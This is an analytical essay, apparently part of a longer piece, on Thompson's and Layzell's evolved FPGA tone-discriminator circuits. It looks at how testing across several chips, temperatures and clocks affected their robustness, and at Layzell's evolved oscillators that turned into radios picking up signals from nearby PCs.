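Another invented example shows how a circuit could pass at every station and fail elsewhere. The circuit tells the tones apart by comparing the length of each cycle, 0.96 milliseconds for the low tone and 0.096 milliseconds for the high one, with a threshold of 0.30 milliseconds. This leaves a margin of slightly more than a factor of three on either side. Heat halves the threshold and cold doubles it. Chip A's large stray capacitances also double the threshold, while chip B's small ones halve it. The circuit can cope with either effect alone.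 The apparatus keeps A hot and B cold, so the two effects cancel at both stations and the threshold stays at 0.30 milliseconds. If the temperatures were exchanged, the effects would reinforce each other. On chip A, the threshold would rise to 1.2 milliseconds, and the circuit would mistake the low tone for the high one. On chip B, it would fall to 0.075 milliseconds, and the circuit would mistake the high tone for the low one.

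None of these stations would lower this circuit's score. The failure would show up only in held-out conditions, which are chips, temperatures or voltages that the experimenter leaves out of scoring and reserves for testing the result.

Thompson nevertheless saw good reason to think that generalising could be made easier for evolution than specialising, and the way the test works gives this some support. A circuit tested on one chip can succeed by exploiting a single quirk of its silicon. When the same 1,800 bits must work on ten different chips, that trick is useless or even harmful on the other nine. A specialist would therefore need several separate tricks, all fitted into 100 cells without interfering with each other. A mechanism that uses only what the chips have in common needs just one set of cells, and a mutation that improves it raises all ten scores together. This advantage grows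 as the chips differ more, so it made sense to choose them from separate batches.

This is a good argument against a circuit that treats every station as a special case. It is weaker in the example of the hot and cold chips above, where one simple mechanism passed because of how the apparatus happened to pair chips with temperatures. Changing the pairings from time to time would help, even if no candidate were ever tested on all of them.

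Evidence from other tasks also suggested that a search may not generalise from a sample. Gordon and Bentley describe how Julian Miller and Peter Thomson tried to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers. When they scored candidates on only part of the multiplication table, the search never produced a circuit that was correct for all of it, even when they drew a new random part of the table in every generation. If operating conditions were like entries in a multiplication table, five stations out of 45 would be far too few.

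Gordon and Bentley report a suggestion by Imamura, Foster and Krings that incomplete testing works especially badly for functions like the multiplier, where every test case carries an equal amount of information about the problem. This is probably less of a problem for conditions inside an operational envelope, which are usually more closely related. A circuit that works at 20 °C and at 40 °C will often work at 30 °C, because delays and currents change smoothly with temperature, whereas a circuit can easily get 3 × 5 right and 3 × 6 wrong. Chips fall somewhere between these two cases. Chips of one type share a layout and a manufacturing process, but a sixth chip may still behave differently from the five that were tested.

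### Using one chip as several

An experimenter who can't afford many chips could get some of the same variation by moving the circuit around on one chip. The XC6216 array has room for 36 blocks of 10 by 10 cells, and Thompson's relocation test had shown that the blocks differ enough to affect the score.

Rotating the circuit would add more variants. Each cell connects to its neighbours in the same way on all four sides, so a program could turn a whole circuit by 90 degrees by rewriting its configuration bits to change north to east, east to south and so on. The logic would stay the same, but signals from horizontal wires would now travel along vertical ones, with slightly different lengths and different neighbours. Four orientations in each of 36 blocks would give 144 versions of every candidate. The program would also have to connect each version to the input and output pins, and those connections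 would add their own delays.

Testing the versions one after another takes time, as it does with separate chips. Running them side by side would be faster, but they would share a power supply and might influence each other through it. A circuit could then evolve to depend on nearby copies of itself.

All 144 moved and rotated versions would sit on silicon from the same batch, in the same package and at nearly the same temperature. Testing them should discourage a circuit from relying on the peculiarities of a few cells, but not from relying on something that is uniform across one chip and different on the next, such as a transistor threshold that is slightly high throughout a batch. Discouraging that kind of reliance takes at least a second chip, preferably from another batch. Varying the temperature and voltage still takes a heater, a cooler and an adjustable power supply.

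## Did robust circuits emerge, and how much search did they take?

The four-chip experiment that Thompson and Layzell reported in 2000 produced a robust circuit. It worked in every condition they tried, and it still worked at −50 °C. The five-chip experiment of 1998 was only a partial success. It's less clear how much search either experiment took, because neither Gordon and Bentley nor Silva and Floriano give the number of generations in their descriptions.

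### Five chips and an evolved population

Thompson started the five-chip search with 50 strings that were closely related but not identical. Their differences had already helped when he moved the circuit to a new region of the original chip. Gordon and Bentley describe a similar effect, which Layzell called populational fault tolerance. When a fault disabled the best circuit in a population, another member could sometimes still perform the task. Layzell found that such members descended from an earlier best design that worked in an essentially different way, and that the population still carried this design in its redundant genes.

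Starting from these strings also had a drawback. The original circuit's timing drifted so quickly with temperature that it could work perfectly only over a range of less than 19.5 °C. Moving its threshold would shift that range up or down without widening it, because the gap between the two tones is fixed. If Thompson's hottest and coldest stations were more than about 20 °C apart, fine adjustments could not have made the old circuit work perfectly at both. The search would have had to reduce the drift or replace the timing mechanism.

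According to Gordon and Bentley, "a level of robustness" evolved in four of five cases. They don't say whether a case was a run or a chip. There were also five chips, but it would be odd to say that robustness evolved in a chip.

If the cases were five separate runs, robustness emerged repeatedly, which would be the best evidence from either experiment that the method is reliable. But four successes in five give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 28 to 99 per cent for the underlying success rate. If every run began with the same 50 strings, the runs would not show how often a search succeeds from a random start.

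If the cases were the five chips, Thompson's circuit coped with four of them and did clearly worse on the fifth. That would still be an improvement on a circuit made for one chip, but it would not be robust across the envelope, because it would have failed in one of the conditions he used for scoring. Gordon and Bentley give no scores for the individual chips, so we can't tell how badly it failed or which condition was responsible.

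They also don't mention a test on a sixth chip, or at a temperature or voltage that Thompson had left out of scoring. Their account therefore supports only the claim that the circuits worked in the conditions used for scoring. They nevertheless conclude that the algorithm and the chip's architecture together favoured circuits that generalise across operating conditions. They contrast this with Miller and Thomson's three-bit multiplier, which never generalised from part of the multiplication table.

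This comparison applies two standards. A multiplier that was right only for the products used in scoring would have counted as a failure, but a tone discriminator counted as a success if it worked at the five stations used for scoring. To compare them by the same standard, Thompson would have had to test his circuits in new conditions.

Another of Miller and Thomson's experiments may be a better guide. They evolved circuits to calculate square roots and scored them on an incomplete set of inputs. Some results were acceptable, in cases where the missing inputs mainly tested the least significant digits, which contributed little to the score. The tone task also tolerates small errors. A slight shift in timing doesn't affect a circuit's score until its threshold gets close to one of the tones, so a discriminator whose timing shifts slightly on a new chip can still give the right output.

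### The position in 1999

A year later, in *Explorations in design space* (1999), Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum reviewed what evolution had achieved in electronics. They proposed three hypotheses: that conventional methods consider only a small part of the space of possible circuits, that evolutionary algorithms can explore some of the rest, and that the algorithms can in practice find designs there that are in some sense better. They considered the first two true and the third a good working hypothesis. They wrote that practically useful but radically unconventional circuits were "in sight".

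That claim is cautious, coming after the five-chip work, and suggests that they did not yet regard any of their unconventional circuits as ready for practical use. Their strategy for robustness was one that the experimenter tailors to the task, the circuit and the medium (here, the silicon). The 1998 envelope fits this description, since Thompson had built it from the factors that disrupted one particular circuit on one type of chip.

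Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum also argued that evolution could take account of requirements other than a circuit's normal behaviour, such as fault tolerance. Thompson had some evidence that fault tolerance might even arise without being selected for. Gordon and Bentley describe his robot controller, which looked up its next state in a small memory. Evolution set every bit of that memory directly, so a bit stuck at the wrong value had much the same effect as a mutation. An evolutionary search tends to settle on solutions whose mutated neighbours also score well, and Thompson reasoned that such a controller should survive many single faults. The evolved controller was quite robust to them.

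He had no easy way to produce equally good controllers without evolution, so he could not test statistically whether evolution was the cause. The argument also doesn't apply well to temperature. A mutation completely changes only one connection, while warming slightly changes every cell. A circuit can tolerate mutations without tolerating warming, which is a good reason to include temperature in the scoring.

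### A circuit that worked on all four chips

For the 2000 experiment, Thompson and Layzell started from a circuit found by random search instead of reusing the evolved population, and improved it by mutation alone. In their slides on the experiment, *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, Silva and Floriano (2009) add that an observer decided when to stop the search. They describe one final circuit but don't say how many runs it took to get it.

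According to Silva and Floriano, this circuit worked well on all the chips and in all the conditions that Thompson and Layzell tested. It kept working at −50 °C, about 70 °C below room temperature. The original circuit's timing had changed by more than 5 per cent per degree. At that rate, a 70 °C change would alter the timing by a factor of 30 or more, while the two tones differ by a factor of only ten. The new circuit was evidently far less sensitive to temperature.

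The temperature of −50 °C was probably outside the range that Thompson and Layzell used for scoring, though Silva and Floriano don't say. Manufacturers usually rate even industrial-grade chips no lower than −40 °C. It would also have been awkward to maintain −50 °C throughout a search, since a simple Peltier heat pump can create a temperature difference of about 70 °C at most. A separate test on the finished circuit seems more likely, which would make −50 °C a held-out condition.

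Another test certainly went beyond the scoring conditions. Thompson and Layzell left the circuit running for 24 hours and saw no unwanted changes in its output, whereas during the search they had scored each candidate on a short series of tones. If faults occurred at random and at a steady rate, a day without one would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate higher than about one every eight hours. An engineer would want a much lower rate in a finished product, but testing every candidate for a day would take too long for any search.

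The evidence that the circuit works on new chips is weaker. Silva and Floriano don't separate the four chips used for scoring from any others, and they give no score for any chip. They also don't report a test at a new supply voltage. The circuit did work in a digital simulation, which has none of a real chip's peculiarities, and this is the best sign, though an indirect one, that it didn't depend on those four chips.

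These details may be unreliable, because Silva and Floriano were students summarising other people's work and made some mistakes. For example, they give one oscillator's frequency as a million MHz, and their slides imply that the program kept the old circuit even when the new one was better, which would have prevented any progress. They also conclude that the circuit was almost perfect "apart from small noises" (in Portuguese, *salvo pequenos ruídos*), which is hard to reconcile with a day of steady output. But the main result, a circuit that worked on every chip they mention, does not depend on these details.

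The circuit's one clear fault was that it took several cycles to switch its output when the tone changed, although half a cycle should have been enough. The original circuit had responded within 200 nanoseconds of the end of a pulse.

The scoring rule barely penalised this delay. Suppose the circuit took five cycles to respond. At 1 kHz that is 5 milliseconds, or 5 per cent of a tone lasting 100 milliseconds, and at 10 kHz it is a tenth as much. With the tones in random order, only about half differ from the one before, so the delay would reduce the circuit's score by less than 3 per cent. It would matter much more if the circuit were used to receive data, because each tone would have to last long enough for the output to catch up.

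### How the circuit became robust

Neither Gordon and Bentley nor Silva and Floriano track the scores of individual chips during a run, so it is unclear whether a circuit worked on one chip first and then on the others, or improved on all of them together.

In 1998 the search started with circuits that already worked well on one chip and had to make them work in new conditions. In 2000, fitness was the score on the worst chip, which probably kept the four scores fairly close together. If a circuit scored 0.6 on three chips and 0.2 on the fourth, a mutation that raised the fourth score to 0.3 would be an improvement even if the other three fell to 0.35, but raising only those three to 0.9 would gain nothing. Good performance on one chip could arise by chance, but selection would not preserve it until the circuit worked as well on the others.

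Silva and Floriano attribute the improvement to mutations that bring no immediate gain. This idea comes from work on neutral networks, which are sets of configurations that have the same fitness and are linked by single mutations. A search can drift through such a network without losing fitness until it reaches a configuration that one more mutation can improve.

Gordon and Bentley report that in the original run, a population that had already converged drifted along neutral networks to better parts of the search space. Vassilev and Miller tested whether such drift helps by forbidding neutral mutations while evolving a three-bit multiplier, and found that evolution made less progress.

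Neutral mutations could matter so much in the four-chip search because any specific change was unlikely, and mutations not involved in an improvement had to be harmless. Each cell had ten multiplexers, nine with four possible inputs and one with two. A mutation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking a particular multiplexer. If that multiplexer had four inputs, the mutation had a 1 in 3 chance of switching it to a particular new one, which makes the chance of that specific change 1 in 3,000. Each copy had three mutations. If the circuit used 32 of its 100 cells, like the original discriminator, each mutation would miss all the working cells 68 per cent of the time.

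On these assumptions, about one copy in 2,200 would have a specific single change and no harmful ones. About one in 2.2 million would have a specific pair of changes. At one second per test, finding the single change would take about 36 minutes and finding the pair about 25 days. If the first change is neutral, the program can keep it until the second turns up, so an improvement that needs both may take hours instead of weeks. The saving would be smaller in practice, since the search may undo the first change before it finds the second. Many different pairs may also work, which would shorten the search whether or not the first change is neutral.

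This only works if a copy can replace its parent when their scores are equal. Silva and Floriano state in their slides that the program removed mutations when the result was worse, which implies it kept them when the result was the same. Real measurements seldom give two exactly equal scores, so noise would have decided between many of these near-identical circuits.

Drifting in this way may have been especially important with only one parent, because the search could not keep slightly different circuits in reserve, as the original population of 50 could. It had to find each variation when it was needed.

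### Time and equipment

In the original run, the tones for 250,000 five-second tests took about 14.5 days to play. Thompson's figure of two to three weeks is long enough to include loading the configurations and other delays.

The run may have been longer than necessary. The last visible spikes disappeared from the output around generation 4,100, after 11.9 days of testing. But Gordon and Bentley write that the run ended for lack of time while fitness was still increasing. Both can be true, because fitness could have kept rising by amounts too small to see on an oscilloscope. Either way, 14.5 days is the length of one run and doesn't establish how long evolution needs to solve the task.

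Testing every circuit on five chips in turn would have raised the total to about 72 days. Testing on all five at once would have kept it at 14.5 days if the number of generations stayed the same, but the combined chip time would still have been about 72 days. Each chip would also have needed its own power supply, temperature control and circuit for averaging the output. The whole apparatus would have had to stay stable for two weeks, because a fault in any chip's setup would distort every candidate's score.

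The main unknown is whether a robust circuit takes more generations to evolve. If it took twice as many, the parallel search would last 29 days. In Thompson's relocation test, the population adapted to one new region of the same chip in 100 generations, or about seven hours of testing. Adapting it to five stations, each with a different chip, temperature and voltage, was much harder, so the 1998 work probably took at least that long. The total search time for the 1998 circuits also includes the 14.5 days spent evolving their ancestors.

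The four-chip experiment used tones of 100 milliseconds instead of 500. If each test still had ten tones, it took one second, and 250,000 tests would have taken 2.9 days. The tests were faster because the tones were shorter, which had nothing to do with robustness. The shorter tones probably also made each measurement noisier, since the average covered a fifth as many cycles.

The program also saved time by rewriting only the parts of the configuration that had changed. To replace a rejected circuit with the next candidate, it had to undo at most three changes and make three new ones, so it altered no more than six multiplexers out of 1,000.

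Testing the circuit in different conditions would have been far slower in simulation. Silva and Floriano report that simulating the final circuit on a 233 MHz Pentium took more than 60,000 times as long as running it on the chip. At that rate, one second of tones would have taken nearly 17 hours to simulate, and a search of 250,000 such tests about 475 years. A modern computer would be much faster, but at the time, using four real chips with their heaters, coolers and power supplies was the only practical way to run these tests.

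### Cells

All the robust circuits had to fit into the same 10 by 10 cell area as the original, so robustness did not require a larger array. The original discriminator used 32 of those cells. Silva and Floriano don't give a total for the four-chip circuit, but they write that its central mechanism occupied only three cells, while its other cells delayed a signal that fed back into that mechanism.

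The clock complicates this comparison because the original circuit did not have one. A 6 MHz clock ticks 300 times during the high half of a 10 kHz wave and 3,000 times during the high half of a 1 kHz wave. An ordinary counter could tell these apart, but counting past 300 takes at least nine one-bit memories, and each cell has only one. A hand-made design of this kind would therefore need at least nine cells, before adding any logic to reset the counter or read the result. The three-cell core is smaller, but a fair comparison would need the total number of cells in each complete circuit.

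More cells would not necessarily have made the circuits more robust. Gordon and Bentley describe work by Masner and colleagues on evolved sorting networks, which put a list of numbers in order. As the networks grew, their tolerance of faults first rose and then fell, so spare parts alone could not explain that tolerance. A larger circuit has more ways to work around a fault but also more parts that can fail. There may be a similar trade-off for changes in timing, since every extra cell on a critical path adds a delay that varies with temperature.

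### How fair is the comparison?

The three experiments used the same task and the same area of cells but differed in almost everything else that could affect the amount of search.

| | Original run (1996) | Five chips (1998) | Four chips (2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 random strings | Final population of the original run | One circuit from a random search |
| Clock | None | None mentioned | 6 MHz, optional |
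| Source of variation | Crossover and an average of 2.7 bit flips | Not described | Three multiplexer changes |
| Length of each tone | 500 ms | Not given | 100 ms |
| Candidates tested | About 250,000 | Not given | Not given |
| Reported result | Worked on one chip over a narrow temperature range | Some robustness in four of five cases | Worked in all conditions tried |

For the circuits of 2000, the program could also control whether each cell's output passed through its flip-flop. This added one bit per cell to the original 18, raising the number of possible configurations from 2^1800 to 2^1900. The extra bits gave the circuits access to the clock, which may have made good solutions much easier to find despite the larger search space.

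The main problem in interpreting the result is the clock, which Thompson had originally ruled out because it would have made the task trivial. Gordon and Bentley mention that the 2000 experiment differed from the original in that the scoring favoured robust circuits and the circuits had a clock. Either difference could explain why the new circuit worked on every chip. A crystal oscillator keeps nearly the same time at different temperatures, so a circuit that used one might have been robust even if Thompson and Layzell had tested it on only one chip during evolution.

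The 1998 experiment apparently used several chips and no clock, and some robustness still emerged. This suggests that scoring circuits on several chips can help by itself, although the evidence is no stronger than the phrase "four out of five cases". Nobody reported evolving circuits on one chip with a clock. If such circuits had also worked on the other three chips, the extra stations would have been unnecessary. If they had failed, Thompson and Layzell would have had strong evidence that testing on several chips made the difference.

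One successful circuit shows that a robust discriminator can be built within those 100 cells and that this kind of search can find one. It is little evidence of how often the search would succeed. If Thompson and Layzell made only one run, a success is not very surprising even if the method works one time in five. If they made several and reported the best, a robust circuit typically took more search than that run did. Letting an observer end the search adds to the uncertainty, because an observer is likely to continue a promising run and abandon a poor one.

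Four chips are also too few to predict how a circuit will perform on a large batch. To be 95 per cent confident that a circuit works on at least 95 per cent of chips, an engineer would have to test it on 59 new chips, chosen at random, and see no failures. This would take few tests compared with evolving the circuit, because each chip needs only one. Chips used for scoring can't count towards the 59, since the search selected the circuit for working on them.

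The missing control runs would not have taken too long either. If each test took one second and each run needed 250,000 tests, four runs on all four chips would have taken 11.6 days. Four separate one-chip runs could then have used the same chips side by side for another 2.9 days. The total would have been about 14.5 days of testing, the same as the original run.

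## What did the robust circuits depend on instead?

Any circuit that solves the tone task must depend on something that keeps time. If everything inside a discriminator with no clock became ten times slower, it would respond to the 1 kHz tone as it used to respond to the 10 kHz tone, only more slowly, and its output would be wrong. Scoring candidates on several chips can change which physical process a circuit uses as its time reference, but it can't remove the need for one.

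Propagation delay is a much steadier reference than the unidentified effect that the original discriminator used. The ring oscillators on the Spartan-6 slowed by less than 0.1 per cent per degree, so cooling by 70 °C would change their timing by about 6 per cent. Even if the older XC6216 was five times as sensitive, the change would be about 30 per cent, while the two tones differ by a factor of ten. A circuit that timed the tones only by adding up gate delays could therefore work at −50 °C without a clock, as long as its threshold wasn't already close to one of the tones.

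Gate delays are far too short to span a pulse in a single pass through the block. The circuit would have to send a signal round a loop and count the laps, and the counter would need cells of its own. Thompson's 1998 circuits apparently had no clock, so any that worked at several temperatures must have used either gate delays in some such way or a slow physical effect that drifted less than the original one. Gordon and Bentley don't say which.

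A crystal oscillator uses a piece of quartz to set its frequency, and the quartz vibrates at a rate that depends mainly on its size and shape. Inexpensive crystal oscillators typically stay within about 0.01 per cent of their stated frequency over their rated temperature range. A single degree of warming would shift the frequency of a ring oscillator like those in the Spartan-6 by almost nine times as much. The crystal is also outside the FPGA, so heating or cooling the chip need not affect it.

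A 6 MHz clock, like the one available in the 2000 experiment, ticks every 167 nanoseconds. A free-running loop of about 17 cells would oscillate at roughly the same rate, since a signal has to travel round the loop twice for each full cycle. The clock therefore made it unnecessary to evolve a small loop, and its ticks were steadier. The search still had to find a circuit that could use ticks 167 nanoseconds apart to produce a pulse hundreds of times as long as that interval.

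### The clock as a rule and as a resource

Designers of digital circuits normally require every loop to pass through at least one memory element that takes in a new value only at a clock tick. Gordon and Bentley explain that this makes designs portable because the manufacturer guarantees that the gates will settle in time within a stated range of conditions, so a circuit that follows the rule should behave the same on any chip of that type.

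Thompson and colleagues had argued that evolution can do without this rule, but dropping it doesn't require removing the clock. The experimenter can supply a clock signal and let the search connect it to all of the circuit, some of it or none. The clock is then one more component available to the search, like an extra gate.

Thompson had already tried this with his robot controller. In a textbook version, the sensor signals and the current state together select a row of the memory, which contains the next state, and a register holds that state until the next clock tick. In Thompson's version, the genotype also determined whether signals waited for the clock. A signal that didn't wait could change the selected row immediately, so the memory could go through several rows between ticks, at a speed that depended on its own delays. A sensor pulse could also take effect as soon as it arrived, so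 its exact timing could influence the robot's movements.

Thompson and colleagues built the controller from only 32 bits of memory and a few flip-flops. The memory could hold, for example, a table of 16 rows with two bits in each, where two sensor signals and a two-bit state select the row. A fully clocked machine with this design has four states, so it can carry at most two bits of information from one tick to the next. According to Gordon and Bentley, the evolved controller mixed clocked and unclocked behaviour and did things that a conventional state machine with such limited resources could not have done.

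The robot shows what a search can gain from an optional clock, but we can learn little from it about robustness. Unclocked signals make a circuit depend on exact delays, which the conventional rule is meant to prevent, and a circuit that mixes clocked and unclocked signals may work well on one piece of hardware but fail on another.

### The circuit with the 6 MHz clock

In the 2000 experiment, the search could clock any cell by routing the cell's output through its flip-flop. Silva and Floriano reproduce a diagram of the final circuit that marks its clocked cells, and Gordon and Bentley also report that the circuit used the clock.

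Clocked cells are weak evidence that selection favored using the clock, because almost any circuit would contain some unless selection worked against them. With random settings, about half of all cells would be clocked. If the circuit had 32 working cells, like the original discriminator, the chance that none of them was clocked would be about one in four billion.

Gordon and Bentley report that the new circuit, unlike the original discriminator, behaved in the PSpice digital simulator exactly as it did on the chip. A digital simulation models the clock and each gate's logic and delay, but not leaking charge or a shared power supply through which one cell could disturb another. The new circuit could therefore work without any of the unidentified physics that the original had needed.

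The delays in a simulator are unlikely to match those of any particular chip, so the simulation also served roughly as a test on one more chip. The evidence would be stronger if Thompson and Layzell had repeated the simulation with a wide range of delays, but Gordon and Bentley mention only that the behaviour matched.

Neither they nor Silva and Floriano explain how the circuit used the ticks to tell the tones apart. But its known structure, a core of three cells with a delayed feedback signal, rules out some possibilities.

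While its input stays constant, a fully clocked circuit that returns to an earlier state repeats the same sequence of states from there. Three one-bit memories have eight possible states, so three clocked cells must start to repeat within eight ticks, or 1.3 microseconds. The faster tone stays high for 50 microseconds, so the cells would be repeating a cycle long before the pulse ended, with no record of how many times they had repeated it.

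If the circuit measured the length of a pulse directly, its delaying cells must have stored most of the information. Unclocked cells store a signal only briefly, because each delays it by less than 5 nanoseconds. Even 97 in a row would hold it for less than three ticks. A clocked cell holds it for up to a tick, and a chain of nine clocked cells, called a shift register, stores the signal's last nine values. If a suitable gate feeds the later values back into the start, the chain can run for 511 ticks before it repeats, which is long enough to distinguish a pulse of 300 ticks from one of 3,000.

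A shift register of this kind has a few gates and a long, delayed feedback path, which fits the description of the evolved circuit. But it could in principle respond within half a cycle of the tone, whereas the evolved circuit took several cycles to switch. The evolved circuit may have combined information from several pulses or used the clock in some less direct way.

It's also unclear whether the circuit broke any conventional design rules. Gordon and Bentley report that the simulation showed a large number of transients, brief changes in a gate's output before it settles. Transients alone don't break a rule, since ordinary logic produces them after every tick and the clock is there partly so that nothing responds to them. They become a problem if they circulate in an unclocked loop or are still under way at the next tick, because the circuit's behaviour then depends on exact delays. Each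 cell delays a signal by less than 5 nanoseconds, so a signal would have to pass through more than 33 unclocked cells to still be travelling at the next tick. In a circuit this small, an unclocked loop, which the search could create, seems the more likely violation.

Thompson interpreted the result as showing that evolution can find circuits that work as digital circuits, and so share their robustness, but that human designers don't explore. The simulation is good evidence that the evolved circuit works digitally. Whether it lies outside the range of human designs depends on what counts as a human design. Its many transients would look untidy to an engineer, but they don't show that no engineer could have arrived at the same circuit.

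Silva and Floriano conclude in their slides that nobody can explain exactly why the circuit works, and that circuits like this are not easy to model. The first claim can be true even though the simulation succeeded, because a simulation can reproduce every signal in a circuit without making it obvious why the circuit works. The second claim describes the original discriminator well, but not this one.

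### What a change of clock would do

Neither account mentions any change to the clock during scoring or testing. The clock isn't among the seven factors Gordon and Bentley list in the operational envelope, and all four chips received the same 6 MHz signal. There was therefore no selection pressure for the circuit to tolerate a different clock.

The consequences depend on the mechanism. Suppose the circuit was in effect a counter, and switched its output if the input stayed high for at least N ticks. The boundary between the two responses would then lie at a tone frequency of

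boundary = clock frequency / 2N

because a tone is high for half of each cycle. With N = 950 and a 6 MHz clock, the boundary is at about 3.2 kHz, which leaves a margin of slightly more than a factor of three on either side. The boundary moves in proportion to the clock. It would reach the low tone if the clock slowed to 1.9 MHz, and the high tone if it sped up to 19 MHz. An ordinary crystal's error of 0.01 per cent would move it by about 0.3 Hz. A counter would be safe from drift, and only someone who replaced the oscillator with a very different one would notice the dependence.

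A circuit could also pass all the tests in a much more fragile way. The tones in the original run had periods of 96 and 960 microseconds, so they stayed high for 48 and 480 microseconds. If the later experiment used the same tones, these pulses lasted 288 and 2,880 clock ticks. Three clocked cells could return to a fixed state whenever the input is low and cycle through seven states while it is high. They would end the short pulse one step past their starting point, because 288 is 41 times 7 plus 1, and the long pulse three steps past it. Further gates could turn that difference into a high or low output, although the cells would not have measured the length of either pulse.

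This invented circuit would work in a digital simulation and at any temperature at which its gates settled between ticks. But if the clock ran fast by one part in 2,880, or 0.035 per cent, the longer pulse would last 2,881 ticks and leave the cells in a different state. That clock error is only three or four times the typical error of a crystal. An equally small change in the tone's frequency would also make the circuit fail.

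There is no evidence that the evolved circuit worked like this, and the 24 hours of steady output count slightly against it, since two separate oscillators would probably have drifted a little relative to each other in that time. But the four-chip apparatus would have given both example circuits the same fitness, although one tolerates a threefold change in the clock and the other fails after a change of less than a tenth of a per cent. A perfect score at a fixed clock frequency is therefore little evidence of how much a circuit depends on that frequency. The test at −50 °C doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of circuit either, unless Thompson and Layzell also cooled the oscillator.

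Running the finished circuit with a 5 MHz oscillator and then a 7 MHz one could have distinguished the two cases in minutes. A counter would still give the right answers, while a circuit that relied on remainders would almost certainly fail.

Varying the clock during evolution would have been nearly as simple, since each chip could have had its own oscillator with a slightly different frequency. The frequencies could not differ too much, however. If the fastest clock were ten times as fast as the slowest, a 10 kHz pulse on one chip would last exactly as many ticks as a 1 kHz pulse on another, and a circuit with no other time reference could not get both right. With a spread of 10 or 20 per cent, a counter could still easily tell the two inputs apart, but tricks that need an exact ratio would fail.

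The temperature and voltage differences between the chips gave some indirect protection. They changed the speed of the gates but not the clock, so they penalised any circuit that needed gate delays to match the clock period precisely. But they could not penalise a circuit that needed a precise match between the clock and the tones, because neither changed from chip to chip.

### The evolved radio

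If selection removes only the dependences that testing exposes, circuits should sometimes come to rely on whatever else stays constant in the laboratory. The clearest example comes from an apparatus unrelated to the multi-chip runs. Layzell (1998) built the circuit board described in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* because commercial FPGAs gave researchers no control over the type of component and let test equipment reach only a small part of the chip. His board was a grid of electronic switches into which he could plug components of his choice. A computer set the switches to control how the components were connected.

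In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe how Layzell used this board to try to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal by itself. The components were ten transistors, and the target frequency was 25 kHz. Designers usually set an oscillator's frequency with a resistor and a capacitor, but Layzell supplied no capacitors.

Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so a score based only on oscillation gave the search nothing to work with. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was just noise. The fitness was

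fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − | f_target − f |)

where a is the average strength of the output, f its average frequency and k a constant. The computer took 20 samples over 2 milliseconds, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies among them. Their ratio rewards a steady frequency, and the last factor is largest when the frequency is on target. For frequencies of 60 Hz or below, the score was simply a. Layzell set that limit so that the search could not pass off mains hum, which is 50 Hz in Britain, as oscillation.

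Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts with a rapidly fluctuating frequency. These circuits were picking up and amplifying radio waves from nearby PCs, and the signals were steady enough over a 2-millisecond sample to earn a good score.

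A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The circuits used the copper tracks on the board as the aerial, connected to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. Layzell confirmed how sensitive this input was by bringing a hand near the board. In many of the circuits that failed to oscillate, the output voltage rose and stayed high until the person moved away or touched an earthed object.

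Layzell had anticipated the stray signal from the mains and written a rule against it, but he had no rule against signals from the PCs, which were part of the equipment and presumably running whenever the search was. Varying the conditions would have been a more general defence. If the computer had also tested each circuit inside a metal enclosure that blocked radio waves, a radio would have lost most of its score there, and Layzell would not have needed to think of the PCs.

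Other circuits on the board came to depend on the measuring equipment and the test procedure. In earlier experiments, some worked only while an oscilloscope was plugged in, because current flowed to earth through its 10-million-ohm input. A simulated circuit also worked once an equivalent resistance was added in place of the oscilloscope. Some of the oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

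When the computer loaded such a circuit again, it worked whether the soldering iron was on or off, but it failed if the computer set the switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell concluded that the circuit probably needed an initial charge that built up only when the switches closed in a particular sequence, and that the disturbance from the iron had upset this condition. Setting the switches in random order for every test would have added almost no time, since loading a circuit took less than a millisecond, but nobody had reason to suspect that the order mattered.

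Bird and Layzell compare these circuits with organisms that specialise in a stable environment. They write that general solutions appear only in organisms whose surroundings vary a great deal. They also point out that sensitivity to the environment can be valuable. The designer of a portable circuit has to eliminate it, but an engineer who wants a new kind of sensor may welcome it. In 1958 Gordon Pask grew threads of iron in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution by passing current between electrodes, and increased the current whenever the device did what he wanted. In about half a day it learned to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. The threads also responded to temperature, vibration and magnetic fields, which allowed the device to develop a sense of hearing that Pask had not designed.

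The radio supports the idea that circuits can rely on anything that testing leaves constant, but it doesn't show that they must. The ten successful runs produced real oscillators in the same laboratory, although the same radio signals were presumably present. The original tone discriminator responded correctly to single pulses, although Thompson had tested it only on continuous tones. Whether a circuit comes to rely on a constant condition seems to depend partly on which solution the search finds first.

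A varying condition creates selection pressure only if the variation lowers a circuit's score when the program compares it with others. The radio signals fluctuated, and the formula included a penalty for an unsteady frequency, but the signals fluctuated too little within 2 milliseconds for the penalty to have much effect.

Simulators also have constant conditions. Gordon and Bentley describe analogue circuits that John Koza and colleagues evolved in a simulator fixed at 27 °C. Koza's team could not build many of them, partly because the simulator allowed currents far higher than real components can carry. Adrian Stoica and colleagues had the opposite problem, as transistor networks they evolved on real hardware often failed in simulation. They then scored some circuits of each generation on hardware and others in a simulator, so that designs that worked in only one of the two tended to die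 out. Thompson and Layzell's robust discriminator worked in both, although they had scored it only on chips.

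## Do later FPGAs and other reconfigurable chips show the same pattern?

For about twenty years, almost nobody checked Thompson's results on newer FPGAs, because the newer chips made such experiments very difficult. Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 family shortly after the tone experiments. It had published what those chips' configuration bits did, but manufacturers kept this information secret for most later chips.

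According to the electronics magazine Elektor, a large FPGA usually loads its configuration from a separate memory chip each time it powers on, so anyone who can read that memory may be able to copy the design or tamper with it. Keeping the configuration format secret makes this harder, and some large FPGAs also support encryption.

A search like Thompson's depends on this information because the experimenter has to know which bits belong to which cells to confine the search to one block, connect that block to the right pins and clamp cells afterwards. On a chip that allows two outputs to drive the same wire, random bits could also cause a short circuit.

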